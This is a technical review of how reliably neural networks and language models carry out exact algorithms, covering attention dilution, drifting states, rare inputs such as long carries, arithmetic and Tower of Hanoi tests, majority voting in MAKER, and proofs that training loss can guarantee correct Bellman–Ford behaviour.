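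They also measured the spread d in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a file of about 4,000 tokens. Each transformer layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel. Across the model's heads, d averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. By the formula above, a head with the average spread can put at most 7% of its weight on any one of 4,000 tokens. The head with the largest spread could still put over 99% on one token, so dilution affects some heads at much shorter input lengths than others.

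Veličković and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training a network with a single head on sets of up to 16 items. Each item had a class and a priority, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It was right on 98.6% of sets of 16 items, 81.3% at 256 items, 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384. With ten classes, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

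One remedy is to divide all the scores by a number below 1, called the temperature, which widens the gaps between them. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the temperature according to how widely the weights were spread, but this raised accuracy at 16,384 items only from 12.4% to 14.0%. A temperature of zero ends the dilution by giving all the weight to the top-scoring item, but the answer is still wrong if the wrong item has the top score.

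Mohsenvand separated these two problems. In the hand-built layer for the card game SET, a temperature tuned for tables of 8 cards began to fail at 48 cards. The scores in that layer are correct, so dilution alone caused the failure. Mohsenvand also trained 20 networks on the priority task and found that their scores were slightly wrong, with a fixed offset for each class of between 2 and 6 thousandths of the range of priorities. Sixteen random priorities are about 60 thousandths apart on average, so the offsets seldom matter in training. Among 4,096 items the average gap is about 0.24 thousandths, so the networks rank items with close priorities by class. At that size the networks were right on 17.6% of sets, and setting the temperature to zero raised this only to 36.3%.

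Mohsenvand's own design compares priorities directly and counts how many other items outrank each one. At zero temperature, its accuracy never fell below 99.95%, even with 16,384 items in a set, and it erred only when the two highest priorities were equal in the computer's arithmetic. The accuracy of a version trained with a softened count fell to 42% at 4,096 items, but the same weights run at zero temperature were right at least 99.96% of the time. In this case, the network had learned the right comparisons, and the averaging in the softened count caused the errors.

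### States that drift

Message-passing networks often combine messages with a maximum, which avoids dilution. But they still pass real numbers from one round to the next, and small errors in those numbers can change the answer. Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković (2023), in *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners*, examined a network trained on Bellman–Ford. Nearly every node that ended with the wrong predecessor had the right one at an earlier step. Bellman–Ford itself cannot lose a correct predecessor once it has found a node's true distance, because no later candidate distance is lower.

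The mistakes typically occurred where two routes had similar lengths. Mirjanić and colleagues suggest that the maximum causes them, because gradient descent adjusts only the message the maximum selects. If the network scores the wrong route slightly higher, training can reinforce that choice without ever trying the other route. They replaced the maximum with softmax at a low temperature, so that gradient descent adjusts both messages. This improved the scores on 15 of the 30 CLRS tasks, but it also brings back the risk of dilution on large inputs.

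The same network had trouble with numbers larger than those in its training data. It got 93% of predecessors right on graphs with half of all possible edges, and 87% on graphs with a quarter of them, where routes are longer. Shrinking all the edge lengths in the sparser graphs by the same factor restored the accuracy. This scaling leaves the shortest routes unchanged, so the size of the numbers must have caused the drop. Whenever the network predicted a distance above 1.5, it chose the wrong predecessor. Mirjanić and colleagues multiplied the states of a stronger network by 0.9 in every round to keep them in range. This helped on ten tasks, but on Bellman–Ford it lowered the average from 98.7% to 84.5%, with large differences between training runs.

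Drift can also occur in a network that matches every hint in training. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, studied breadth-first search, which starts at a source node and in each round marks every node next to one it has already marked. They trained 23 copies of a network from different random starting weights. The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the search took no more than five rounds on 99% of them. Six copies failed on long chains of tightly connected clusters, even though they had reproduced every hint on every training graph. One of them was exact for 15 steps, marked some nodes too early at step 16, and had marked every node by step 17.

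The trigger was an input that breadth-first search does not need, each node's number of neighbours divided by eight. In training, this input averaged 0.62 and exceeded 1.38 for only 1% of nodes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi caused the failure by setting the input to a fixed value at every node. In one copy, the false marks began after 48 steps at a value of 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after 2 steps at 3.0. Nodes that the search had not yet reached drifted towards "marked" throughout, and a higher input made them drift faster.

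Holding the input at 1.0, without changing the weights, made all six copies exact on every test graph. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training set also prevented the failure. So the network could run the algorithm, but nothing in the original training graphs steered gradient descent toward a version that stays correct for longer.

That explanation does not cover every case. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained three standard networks that do not receive the number of neighbours. Of the 25 training runs that fitted small graphs well, four produced the same kind of false marks on large ones. The false marks began at nearly the same step on sparse and dense graphs, and their cause is still unknown.

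Running a network for many rounds can be enough to reveal its drift from the algorithm. Mohsenvand tested Bellman–Ford networks on a map of 250 towns, the farthest of which was 63 roads from the source. After 71 rounds, a design that carries real numbers between rounds had the right predecessor for 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 towns in three training runs, and each run had been more accurate in an earlier round. Another design, which rebuilds its state in every round from yes-or-no comparisons, was right for all 250 towns in all three runs. The second design had some advantage because it adds road lengths by a fixed rule instead of having to learn addition.

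### When small error rates add up

The more steps a procedure has, the more likely a network is to make a mistake while imitating it. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all T steps are correct is (1 − ε)ᵀ, or roughly e^(−εT). With an error rate of 0.001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is flawless 37% of the time. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about 0.00001. Insertion sort on 1,000 items in random order takes about 250,000 comparisons, so a network with an error rate of 0.001 per comparison would practically never complete a flawless run.

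Independence is a strong assumption, and the networks above violate it. The six faulty breadth-first networks were exact for a while and then wrong almost everywhere, rather than having a small constant chance of failing at each step. An average error rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how many runs are flawless. Suppose every run has 1,000 steps. If a network gets every step wrong on one input in a thousand and makes no mistakes on the rest, its error rate is 0.001 per step and 99.9% of its runs are flawless. If it instead makes exactly one mistake in every run, its error rate is the same but none of its runs are flawless.

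Mistakes also tend to lead to more mistakes, because the first one can put the network in a state that did not occur in training. Many training methods make this worse by supplying the correct state at each step, so the network is not trained to recover from its own errors. Running the same network on the same input again does not help, since a deterministic program repeats its mistakes. The same cautions apply to estimates of how long a language model can work without an error.

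However, a run can contain an error and still end correctly if later steps fix it, which depends on the algorithm. Suppose a network running Bellman–Ford makes one node's distance estimate too high. As long as the source keeps its estimate of 0, later rounds will recompute the distance through each neighbour and bring the estimate back down. If the estimate is too low, the algorithm never corrects it, because it always keeps the smaller number, and other nodes may then use it to compute their own estimates.

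Sorting algorithms differ in the same way. Bubble sort can undo a wrong swap in a later pass. Insertion sort never compares the same two items twice, so one wrong comparison leaves them in the wrong order permanently.

Rounding is a more general form of repair. If a network's state has moved slightly away from a valid code, rounding returns it exactly to that code, so small errors cannot build up over many steps. Digital circuits and the redesigned insertion-sort network both rely on this principle. If the state has moved so far that another code is closer, rounding selects that code instead, and a small numerical error becomes a wrong step.

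### Inputs that random tests miss

Some networks pass tests on long random inputs but fail on inputs with a simple pattern. The best-known example is the Neural GPU, which Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) trained to add and multiply binary numbers in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. It stores the input in a grid of states and updates each cell from nearby cells, using more rounds for longer inputs. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits. This result came from the best of 729 training runs with different settings, and usually only a few of those runs worked at that length. In *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, Freivalds and Liepins (2017) made training more reliable, and all their trained models had an error below 1% at 100 times the training length.

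Price, Zaremba and Sutskever had already found in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) that trained models break down on long carries. When we add 1 to the binary number 01111111, a carry travels through all seven ones. When we add two random binary numbers, a carry continues through a place only if exactly one of the two digits there is 1, which happens half the time. A carry therefore travels through k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20.

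The trained models were right on over 99% of long random sums but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. Such a carry appears in only about one in 2,000 random sums of 2,000-bit numbers, so a network that gets all of those sums wrong can still score 99.95%.

Training on long carries let models handle longer carries, but they still failed beyond a certain length. Models trained this way on 20-digit numbers usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30. Price and colleagues also trained a model for decimal addition 1,121 times from different random starts. In 94% of the runs, the model failed at carries of 7 to 9 digits. In another 5.5%, it handled carries up to at least 33 digits, and the best model reached 112. From this pattern, they estimated that getting one model that handles 1,000-digit carries would take about 200 million training runs.

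Some multiplication models with an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but not when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One such model failed on 38 of the 100 products of two single digits padded with zeros in this way. Models from different training runs failed on different products, so Price and colleagues could remove these errors by averaging several models. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all the models failed on them.

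*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) tests for such patterns directly. The stricter of its two tests includes numbers made of a single repeated digit, and a network passes at a given length only if it handles every pair of such numbers. This covers a known weakness, but testers can include only the patterns they think of. The paper also extracts controllers, with proofs of correctness, from trained networks.

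Graph tasks have their own rare patterns. One CLRS task is to find strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another along directed edges. Mohsenvand found that most of one network's errors involved components with edges coming in from outside at several nodes. Small random graphs seldom contain such components. Training on graphs built to contain more of them raised the score on 64-node graphs from 90.0% to 98.2%.

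Mohsenvand then automated the search for missing cases. A program changed small graphs one edge at a time and kept those on which several trained models disagreed. Adding these graphs to the training set brought the score to 97.1% without anyone diagnosing the problem. The method would miss errors that appear only on larger graphs and errors that all the models share.

### Current scores on CLRS

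The best average on the CLRS benchmark's standard test has risen from about 51% in 2022 to about 97%. *GraphIR* (2026), which uses a language model to search for better network designs, reports about 76% for Triplet-GMPNN, a widely used message-passing network, and 89% for the best design its search found. *FloydNet*'s 96.64% average includes ten scores from runs with hints, and its average without hints is 94.81%.

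Mohsenvand also trained a separate network for each task. These averaged 97.04%, slightly below the 97.20% of the single network for all thirty tasks. Picking the more suitable of two designs for each task gives 97.98%, but some of those picks came after the results were known. The choices registered in advance average 94.77%.

These averages combine very different results across tasks. The separate networks scored 73% on depth-first search, while FloydNet scored 100%. By contrast, Mohsenvand's comparison-based design was right on every test input, in every training run, for 9 of the 12 tasks whose answers depend only on how the input numbers compare.

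For tasks such as Bellman–Ford, the benchmark also gives credit for each correct node, even if other nodes in the same graph are wrong. If a network gets 97% of nodes right and its errors are independent, it solves only 14% of 64-node graphs completely. The share is higher if the errors cluster in a few graphs, but the average score does not measure clustering.

Results on larger inputs are less settled. *FloydNet* extends the tests to 256 items, where its networks trained without hints generally did better than those trained with them. Difficulty also depends on the length of the routes, and in the standard Bellman–Ford test the longest of the shortest routes in each graph has only four to seven edges. Mohsenvand trained one network on eleven of the hardest tasks and tested it on graphs with much longer routes. On Bellman–Ford, it scored 77.3% at 256 nodes.

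On chain-shaped graphs of 64 nodes, the same size as in the standard test, the network scored 50.9%. In those graphs, 49% of the nodes are unreachable from the source, and the correct answer for each is to point to itself, so these nodes alone could account for nearly all of the score. A version that does half of its work with exact comparisons scored 98.2% on the 256-node graphs and 96.8% on the chains, though each figure comes from a single training run.

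## How reliably do language models carry out long exact procedures?

Large language models learn from text that describes long addition, long multiplication and many other algorithms. They can also write out intermediate results before answering and use them in later steps, which is called chain of thought. Reasoning models are language models trained to do this at length. Many products also let a model call a calculator or run code, so researchers forbid these tools when they want to measure what the network itself can do.

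### Long sums and products

In October 2026, Mohsenvand (*Sketchpad*, 2026) tested ten language models on the same 220 problems, with 20 at each length. The models had to compute the exact sum or product of two numbers. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, including their working. The table shows how many problems five of the models got right.

| Model | Sums, 10 to 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 2 to 20 digits |
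|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 50 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 99 of 120 |

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers by hand takes 400 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions, and four of these models got every such problem right. Their errors were on the long sums. Nine of Gemini's 13 errors occurred because it ran out of tokens, which a user would notice. The seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are harder to spot, because both models gave complete answers well within the token limit. These wrong answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits.

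A model that answers all 20 problems of a given length correctly could still have an error rate as high as about 14% at that length, with 95% confidence. Mohsenvand also ran each model only once per problem, so a difference of a few problems between two models could be chance.

Longer tests would narrow the uncertainty, but Mohsenvand proves that no finite set of tests is enough in general when each step can read all the earlier ones, as in chain of thought. The proof constructs a network that always gives the right next state a lead of R over the wrong one, then adds an attention head that raises the wrong state's score. After n tokens, k of which are input symbols, the head adds

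4Rk / (S + n)

where S is a constant built into the head. Suppose the longest test has M tokens, and set S = 3M + 5. The wrong state overtakes the right one only if 4k is greater than 3M + 5 + n. Since k is at most n, this can happen only when n is greater than M, so the network passes every test and can still fail on a longer run. Nobody has found such a head in a commercial model, but passing the tests doesn't exclude one.

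### Misalignment and carrying

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models of the previous generation to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. Every model that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% by GPT-5 and 92% by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

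One error is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. How a model splits numbers into tokens probably contributes to this. GPT-5 groups digits in threes from the left, leaving any remaining digits in a shorter last group, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

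The other kind of error occurs in columns that add up to 9 or 10, including any incoming carry. The models sometimes carried a 1 when the total was 9, or failed to carry it when the total was 10. Bie and colleagues found that these errors looked largely random, independent of each other and equally likely in every such column. About 19% of the columns in a random sum are of this type, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 of them. A model that gets 1% of them wrong completes about 83% of 100-digit sums without this kind of error.

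### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A short program solves it by calling itself to move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moving the largest disk to the third peg, and calling itself again to move the other n − 1 disks on top of it. If the program is correct for n − 1 disks, it is correct for n. It takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves without changing the rules.

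Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The researchers, who worked at Apple, analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens and checked every move with a simulator. Ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, while reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, reported that performance on the Tower of Hanoi drops after five or six disks, which require 31 and 63 moves.

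Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote out less reasoning as problems neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded from this that the models had fundamental limits in exact computation and in how their reasoning scales.

A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human co-author credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the tests failed to separate reasoning from output length. If writing one move takes ten tokens, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the output limit even without any tokens for reasoning. This is a good explanation for failures on the tallest towers. But a seven-disk solution needs only about 1,300 tokens, so the limit alone does not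 explain a collapse that begins at that height.

The reply also points out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat whenever there were more than three pairs. A boat that size makes the puzzle unsolvable with six or more pairs, so a score of zero on those puzzles doesn't measure the models' ability.

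Another objection, which is fair as a point about planning, is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty because each move in a tall tower follows from the same simple rule. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) note in *LEAD* that the same models could write a program that prints the whole solution, and they conclude that researchers should test planning and execution separately. Length does matter for execution, since one wrong move can spoil the result. Most plausibly, the 2025 models could produce the algorithm but could not follow it reliably for long. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how reasoning is defined.

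The length of procedure that models could carry out also varied widely and changed quickly. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could execute in one reply. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while models without chain of thought managed only a few. The paper also found that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier mistakes, and that removing this history reduces the problem. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reported a model working through MD5, a standard checksum function, in 196 tool calls that depended on one another, with tools doing the individual operations.

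### A million steps with voting

MAKER, a system built by Meyerson and colleagues, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives only the information needed for that move, and returns the move and the resulting position. Ordinary code passes the position to the next call, so no call includes a long history.

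MAKER also prompts the model several times for each move. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. MAKER treats the answers as votes and keeps prompting until one answer has k more votes than any other. It discards badly formatted responses because they are more likely to contain other mistakes.

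Suppose that only two answers compete, and that each vote is independently right with probability p. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is

p^(w+k) · (1 − p)^w

Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability

p^w · (1 − p)^(w+k)

The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the second, whatever w is and whatever order the votes come in. Every winning sequence has exactly one such partner, so the right answer's total chance of winning is also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times the wrong answer's. The vote ends eventually with probability 1, so the two chances add up to 1, which gives

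P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.99 and k = 4, (1 − p)/p is 1/99, and its fourth power is about 1 in 96 million. The chance of getting all 2²⁰ − 1 moves right is therefore about (1 − 1/96,000,000)^1,048,575, or 0.989. The table gives the result for other values of k.

| Required lead k | Chance that one move is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right | Average votes per move |
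|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 99.99% | 5.1 |

Raising k by one allows about 99 times as many moves for the same risk and requires roughly one more vote per move. This is why Meyerson and colleagues could use relatively small models that had no training in long reasoning.

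The calculation assumes, as Meyerson and colleagues do, that people have divided the task into steps correctly. It also assumes that the votes on a move are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one on every move. Having only two competing answers is the least favourable case, since several wrong answers would split the wrong votes among them.

If a model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one, voting makes the final answer less accurate. With p = 0.4, the right answer wins 16% of the time at k = 4 and less than 2% at k = 10. Pushkin and Abbé found that this happens in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of n pieces swap places along a line. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini never exceeded 8% on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero for most moves but above 50% for a few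 hard ones once n reached 12. The model kept giving the same wrong answer on those moves, so extra votes did not help. Checkers Jumping takes only 168 moves with 12 pieces in each group, yet one-move-at-a-time voting failed on it after succeeding on a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi.

In Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, the model continues for eight moves whenever its votes on the next move disagree. A mistake often leads to a visible contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. LEAD also combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions. With LEAD, o4-mini solved puzzles up to n = 13. The hard moves differ between models, so a vote among different models might also help.

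MAKER's assurance is therefore statistical. Even if p is 0.99 on every move, about one run in 92 would contain an error. The value of p is also estimated from samples, which could miss a few positions where the model is usually wrong. A simulator can replay a finished list of moves to confirm that it is correct, but that doesn't guarantee the next solution. The short recursive program, by contrast, has been proved correct for every number of disks.

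### Consistency on easy questions

Because models choose tokens randomly, they can also answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture aren't steaming. The questions form families of four close variants.

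The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when a model got credit for a family only if it was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants. All five could solve every family when they needed only one success in several tries, so their failures came mostly from inconsistent use of an ability they had.

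These figures do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question for a family only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Questions with pictures also account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Only 32 questions are about following symbolic rules, and 12 are about basic arithmetic. The exam gives better evidence that one correct answer doesn't establish reliability than about how models handle long calculations.

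### How models add numbers internally

Interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a network to find out how it produces its outputs. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) found that a model adds by combining a rough estimate of the sum with exact information about remainders. The layers that process each position separately mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly compute its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The model added less accurately when the researchers removed these components, which shows that it uses them to add.

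Suppose the correct sum is 108. It leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and 3 when divided by 5, so its last digit must be 8. If the rough estimate places the sum between 104 and 112, only 108 fits. The method gives an exact answer as long as the estimate is close enough and the remainders are right.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a compatible geometric account. Models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. The distance along the spring reflects a number's size, and the angle around it repeats at regular intervals, as a remainder does. To add a and b, the model combines their positions into the position for a + b.

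Other studies have found a mixture of mechanisms. Bie and colleagues cite work, mainly on Llama models, in which several flawed mechanisms each push the model towards the right answer. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe research that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. They also discuss Wen and colleagues' explanation of carrying errors, in which the model adds up the influence of all the columns to the right as one continuous quantity, then rounds it down to get the carry. This quantity is 0.9 for one column that sums to 9 and 0.9999 for four such columns, so neither case produces a carry. If the last of the four sums to 10 instead, the quantity is exactly 1 and there is a carry. A small amount of internal noise can hide a difference of 0.0001, and the difference shrinks tenfold with each additional column that sums to 9. A model that relied on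 this method alone would fail when enough of these columns occurred in a row, as the Neural GPU did on long carries.

Bolton and colleagues tested the same explanation on multiplication, using five small models and 16,991 problems with numbers of up to four digits, and found that it did not fit. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer still had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even) 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% if the wrong digit were chosen at random. The model may therefore track a digit's parity more reliably than its exact value, which would fit the findings about remainders. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma models of similar size.

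These mechanisms are approximations, not a general algorithm for addition. Together they give the right answer for short numbers, but nobody has shown that they do so for numbers of every length. The models in this research were also small or older ones that answered without writing out intermediate steps. A model that writes out a long sum column by column needs these mechanisms only for small additions, and it can store each carry exactly, as a token in the text. Writing out the steps probably explains much of the gap between the small models' failures on three-digit products and the leading models' success with 20-digit ones. However, the long calculation is then only as reliable as the model's ability to find the right column and copy the right digit hundreds of times in a row.

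A small network can learn a rule that works on inputs much longer than its training examples. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with 321 adjustable numbers, trained to multiply binary numbers of two to six bits. The network is a cellular automaton, which repeatedly applies the same small rule at every place in a grid. It got every test product right at each length tried, up to 4,096 bits, and all ten training runs succeeded. With 81 adjustable numbers, three of ten runs succeeded, and most of the failures involved misplaced carries.

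## Can training produce a network that provably runs an algorithm?

A perfect test record on numbers of up to 4,096 bits does not prove that a network will be right on inputs nobody has tried. A proof must show that some checkable fact about the trained network, such as its loss on a particular training set, guarantees this. Researchers now have such proofs for several small networks. Some show that the network is exactly right and others that its error stays below a stated limit, but most depend on conditions that ordinary training may not meet.

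### When a low training loss is a proof

For Bellman–Ford, a low enough loss on a few small graphs can prove that a network works on graphs of every size. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, showed this for message-passing networks in which each node takes the minimum of its incoming messages. Their simplest example performs one round of the algorithm with five adjustable numbers, w, p, q, b and c:

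h(v) = σ( w · min over u of σ( p·x(u) + q·ℓ(u, v) + b ) + c )

Here x(u) is the current distance estimate at node u, and σ replaces negative values with zero. The minimum runs over v's neighbours and v itself, which counts as a neighbour at distance zero. The formula matches the Bellman–Ford update if w·p = 1, w·q = 1, w·b + c = 0, w > 0 and b ≥ 0. Many settings satisfy these conditions. For example, if w = 0.5, p = q = 2, b = 3 and c = −1.5, each message contributes 0.5 · (2x + 2ℓ + 3) − 1.5 = x + ℓ.

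The training set has eight graphs. Four have a source and one other node, joined by an edge of length a, where a is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The non-source node starts at β, which stands in for infinity and is larger than any route length, and should end at a. The other four graphs are three-node paths whose first edge has length 10, 12, 14 or 16 and whose second edge has length 0. The middle node already holds its correct distance, and the last node should end with the same value.

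Suppose the network gets every node in these graphs exactly right. On the one-edge graphs, this means that

σ( w · min( σ(p·β + b), σ(q·a + b) ) + c ) = a

The term with β does not depend on a. It can be the smaller of the two for at most one of the four lengths, because otherwise two different lengths would give the same output. If q·a + b is negative, σ turns it into zero and the output again does not depend on a, so this can also happen at most once. For at least two of the lengths, therefore,

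w·q·a + (w·b + c) = a

A straight line that returns its own input at two different points has slope 1 and intercept 0, so w·q = 1 and w·b + c = 0. The three-node paths give w·p = 1 by the same reasoning. If w were negative, p and q would also be negative, and the minimum would be the β term for all four lengths. If b were negative, the source would output the positive value −w·b instead of 0. The five numbers therefore satisfy every condition, and the network performs a Bellman–Ford round correctly on any graph whose edge lengths are zero or more and add up to less than β.

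Small training errors lead to small errors on other allowed graphs. If every output on the eight training graphs is within ε/20 of the right value, then on any allowed graph the output for a true value x is between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε. For example, if the training errors are below 0.005, then ε is 0.1 and the output for a true distance of 50 is between 44.9 and 55.1. Eight examples are enough for this guarantee only because the formula has so few possible shapes.

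### The same proof for larger networks

A network with thousands of weights has far more freedom, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty of η to the loss for every non-zero weight. Their networks have L message-passing rounds, and the small networks inside each round have m layers. Such a network can implement K rounds of Bellman–Ford, where K is at most L, with mL + mK + K non-zero weights. They prove that a network with fewer has a large error on at least one training graph.

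The theorem requires η to be so small that the whole penalty for these weights costs less than an error of one half at a single training node. A network therefore cannot lower its loss by dropping a weight that it needs. A network with even one weight too many has a loss at least η above the minimum. Any network within ε of the minimum, where ε is less than η, must then have exactly the minimum number of non-zero weights. With so few weights, each round that does any real work can only compute

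h(v, k) = μₖ · min over u of ( h(u, k−1) + νₖ · ℓ(u, v) )

Additional training graphs, which are paths with carefully chosen edge lengths, force the multipliers μₖ and νₖ close to values that reproduce Bellman–Ford. By the theorem, the network's output on every allowed graph is within a relative error of Mε of the K-round distance, where M is the total number of reachable nodes across all the training graphs.

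For example, if K, L and m are all 2, the algorithm needs 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 non-zero weights. If M is 100, η must be below 1/(2 · 100 · 10) = 0.0005. If an engineer picks 0.0004, the lowest possible loss is 10 · 0.0004 = 0.004. A trained network with a loss of 0.0041 is within 0.0001 of that minimum, so its relative error is at most 100 · 0.0001, or 1%. From the training loss alone, the engineer knows that the network's output for a two-round distance of 50 will be between 49.5 and 50.5, whether the graph has ten nodes or ten million.

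K stays fixed, however, so this network finds only the best route of at most two edges. Running it repeatedly covers longer routes, but the error limits compound. After 50 runs, which cover routes of up to 100 edges, an error limit of 1% per run guarantees only that the output is between 61% and 164% of the true distance.

The theorem also does not guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. Gradient descent cannot directly minimize a penalty that counts nonzero weights, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count the same. Nerem and colleagues therefore replaced the count with the sum of the weights' absolute values, which gradient descent can lower gradually. They trained a network with two rounds and 64 units per hidden layer, and report that its final loss met the theorem's conditions. On 200 test graphs with up to 200 nodes, its average relative error was 0.6%,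 against 28.8% for a network trained without a penalty. When they ran each network three times in a row on sparse random graphs of 1,000 nodes, the errors were 0.4% and 9.5%.

The trained network multiplied all distances by some number in the first round and divided by the same number in the second, so its intermediate values differed from the algorithm's. The theorem allows this because it constrains the final distances but not the scale of the intermediate values.

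### Covering every input with a finite training set

Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, prove a result for a whole class of algorithms. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a function's output can change. If the constant is B, moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most B · r. For many networks, engineers can calculate an upper limit on this constant from the weights.

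Let f be the network, f* the algorithm, x any input and t the training input nearest to x. Then

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(t)| + |f(t) − f*(t)| + |f*(t) − f*(x)|

The middle term is the network's error on a training example. The other two are small if t is close to x and neither function changes quickly. Wittig and colleagues therefore train on a cover, a set with a member within distance r of every possible input. They also add a penalty to the loss if the network's calculated Lipschitz bound exceeds the algorithm's. A low enough total loss then bounds the error on every input.

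For example, suppose both constants are at most 10 and the largest acceptable error is 0.1. With r = 0.004, the outer terms contribute at most 0.04 each, which leaves 0.02 for training error. If the input is a single number between 0 and 1, 125 training examples are enough. If the input is ten such numbers, and distance is the largest difference in any of them, a grid with the same spacing has 125¹⁰ points, or about 9 × 10²⁰.

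A finite set can cover graphs of unlimited size because, after K rounds, a node's output depends only on the part of the graph within K edges, and a minimum isn't affected by how many neighbours sent the same message. Suppose the possible messages lie in a bounded range, and we divide that range into 100 cells. However many neighbours a node has, the set of occupied cells is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 10³⁰. The cover is therefore finite but far too large to use. Wittig and colleagues acknowledge that their general theorem proves a suitable training set exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it.

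Their conditions hold for networks that combine messages with a minimum, a maximum, a mean or a suitably normalised sum. The algorithms covered include K rounds of Bellman–Ford and a standard method for the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. That method considers one item per round, so the guarantee extends to any weight limit but only to a fixed number of items.

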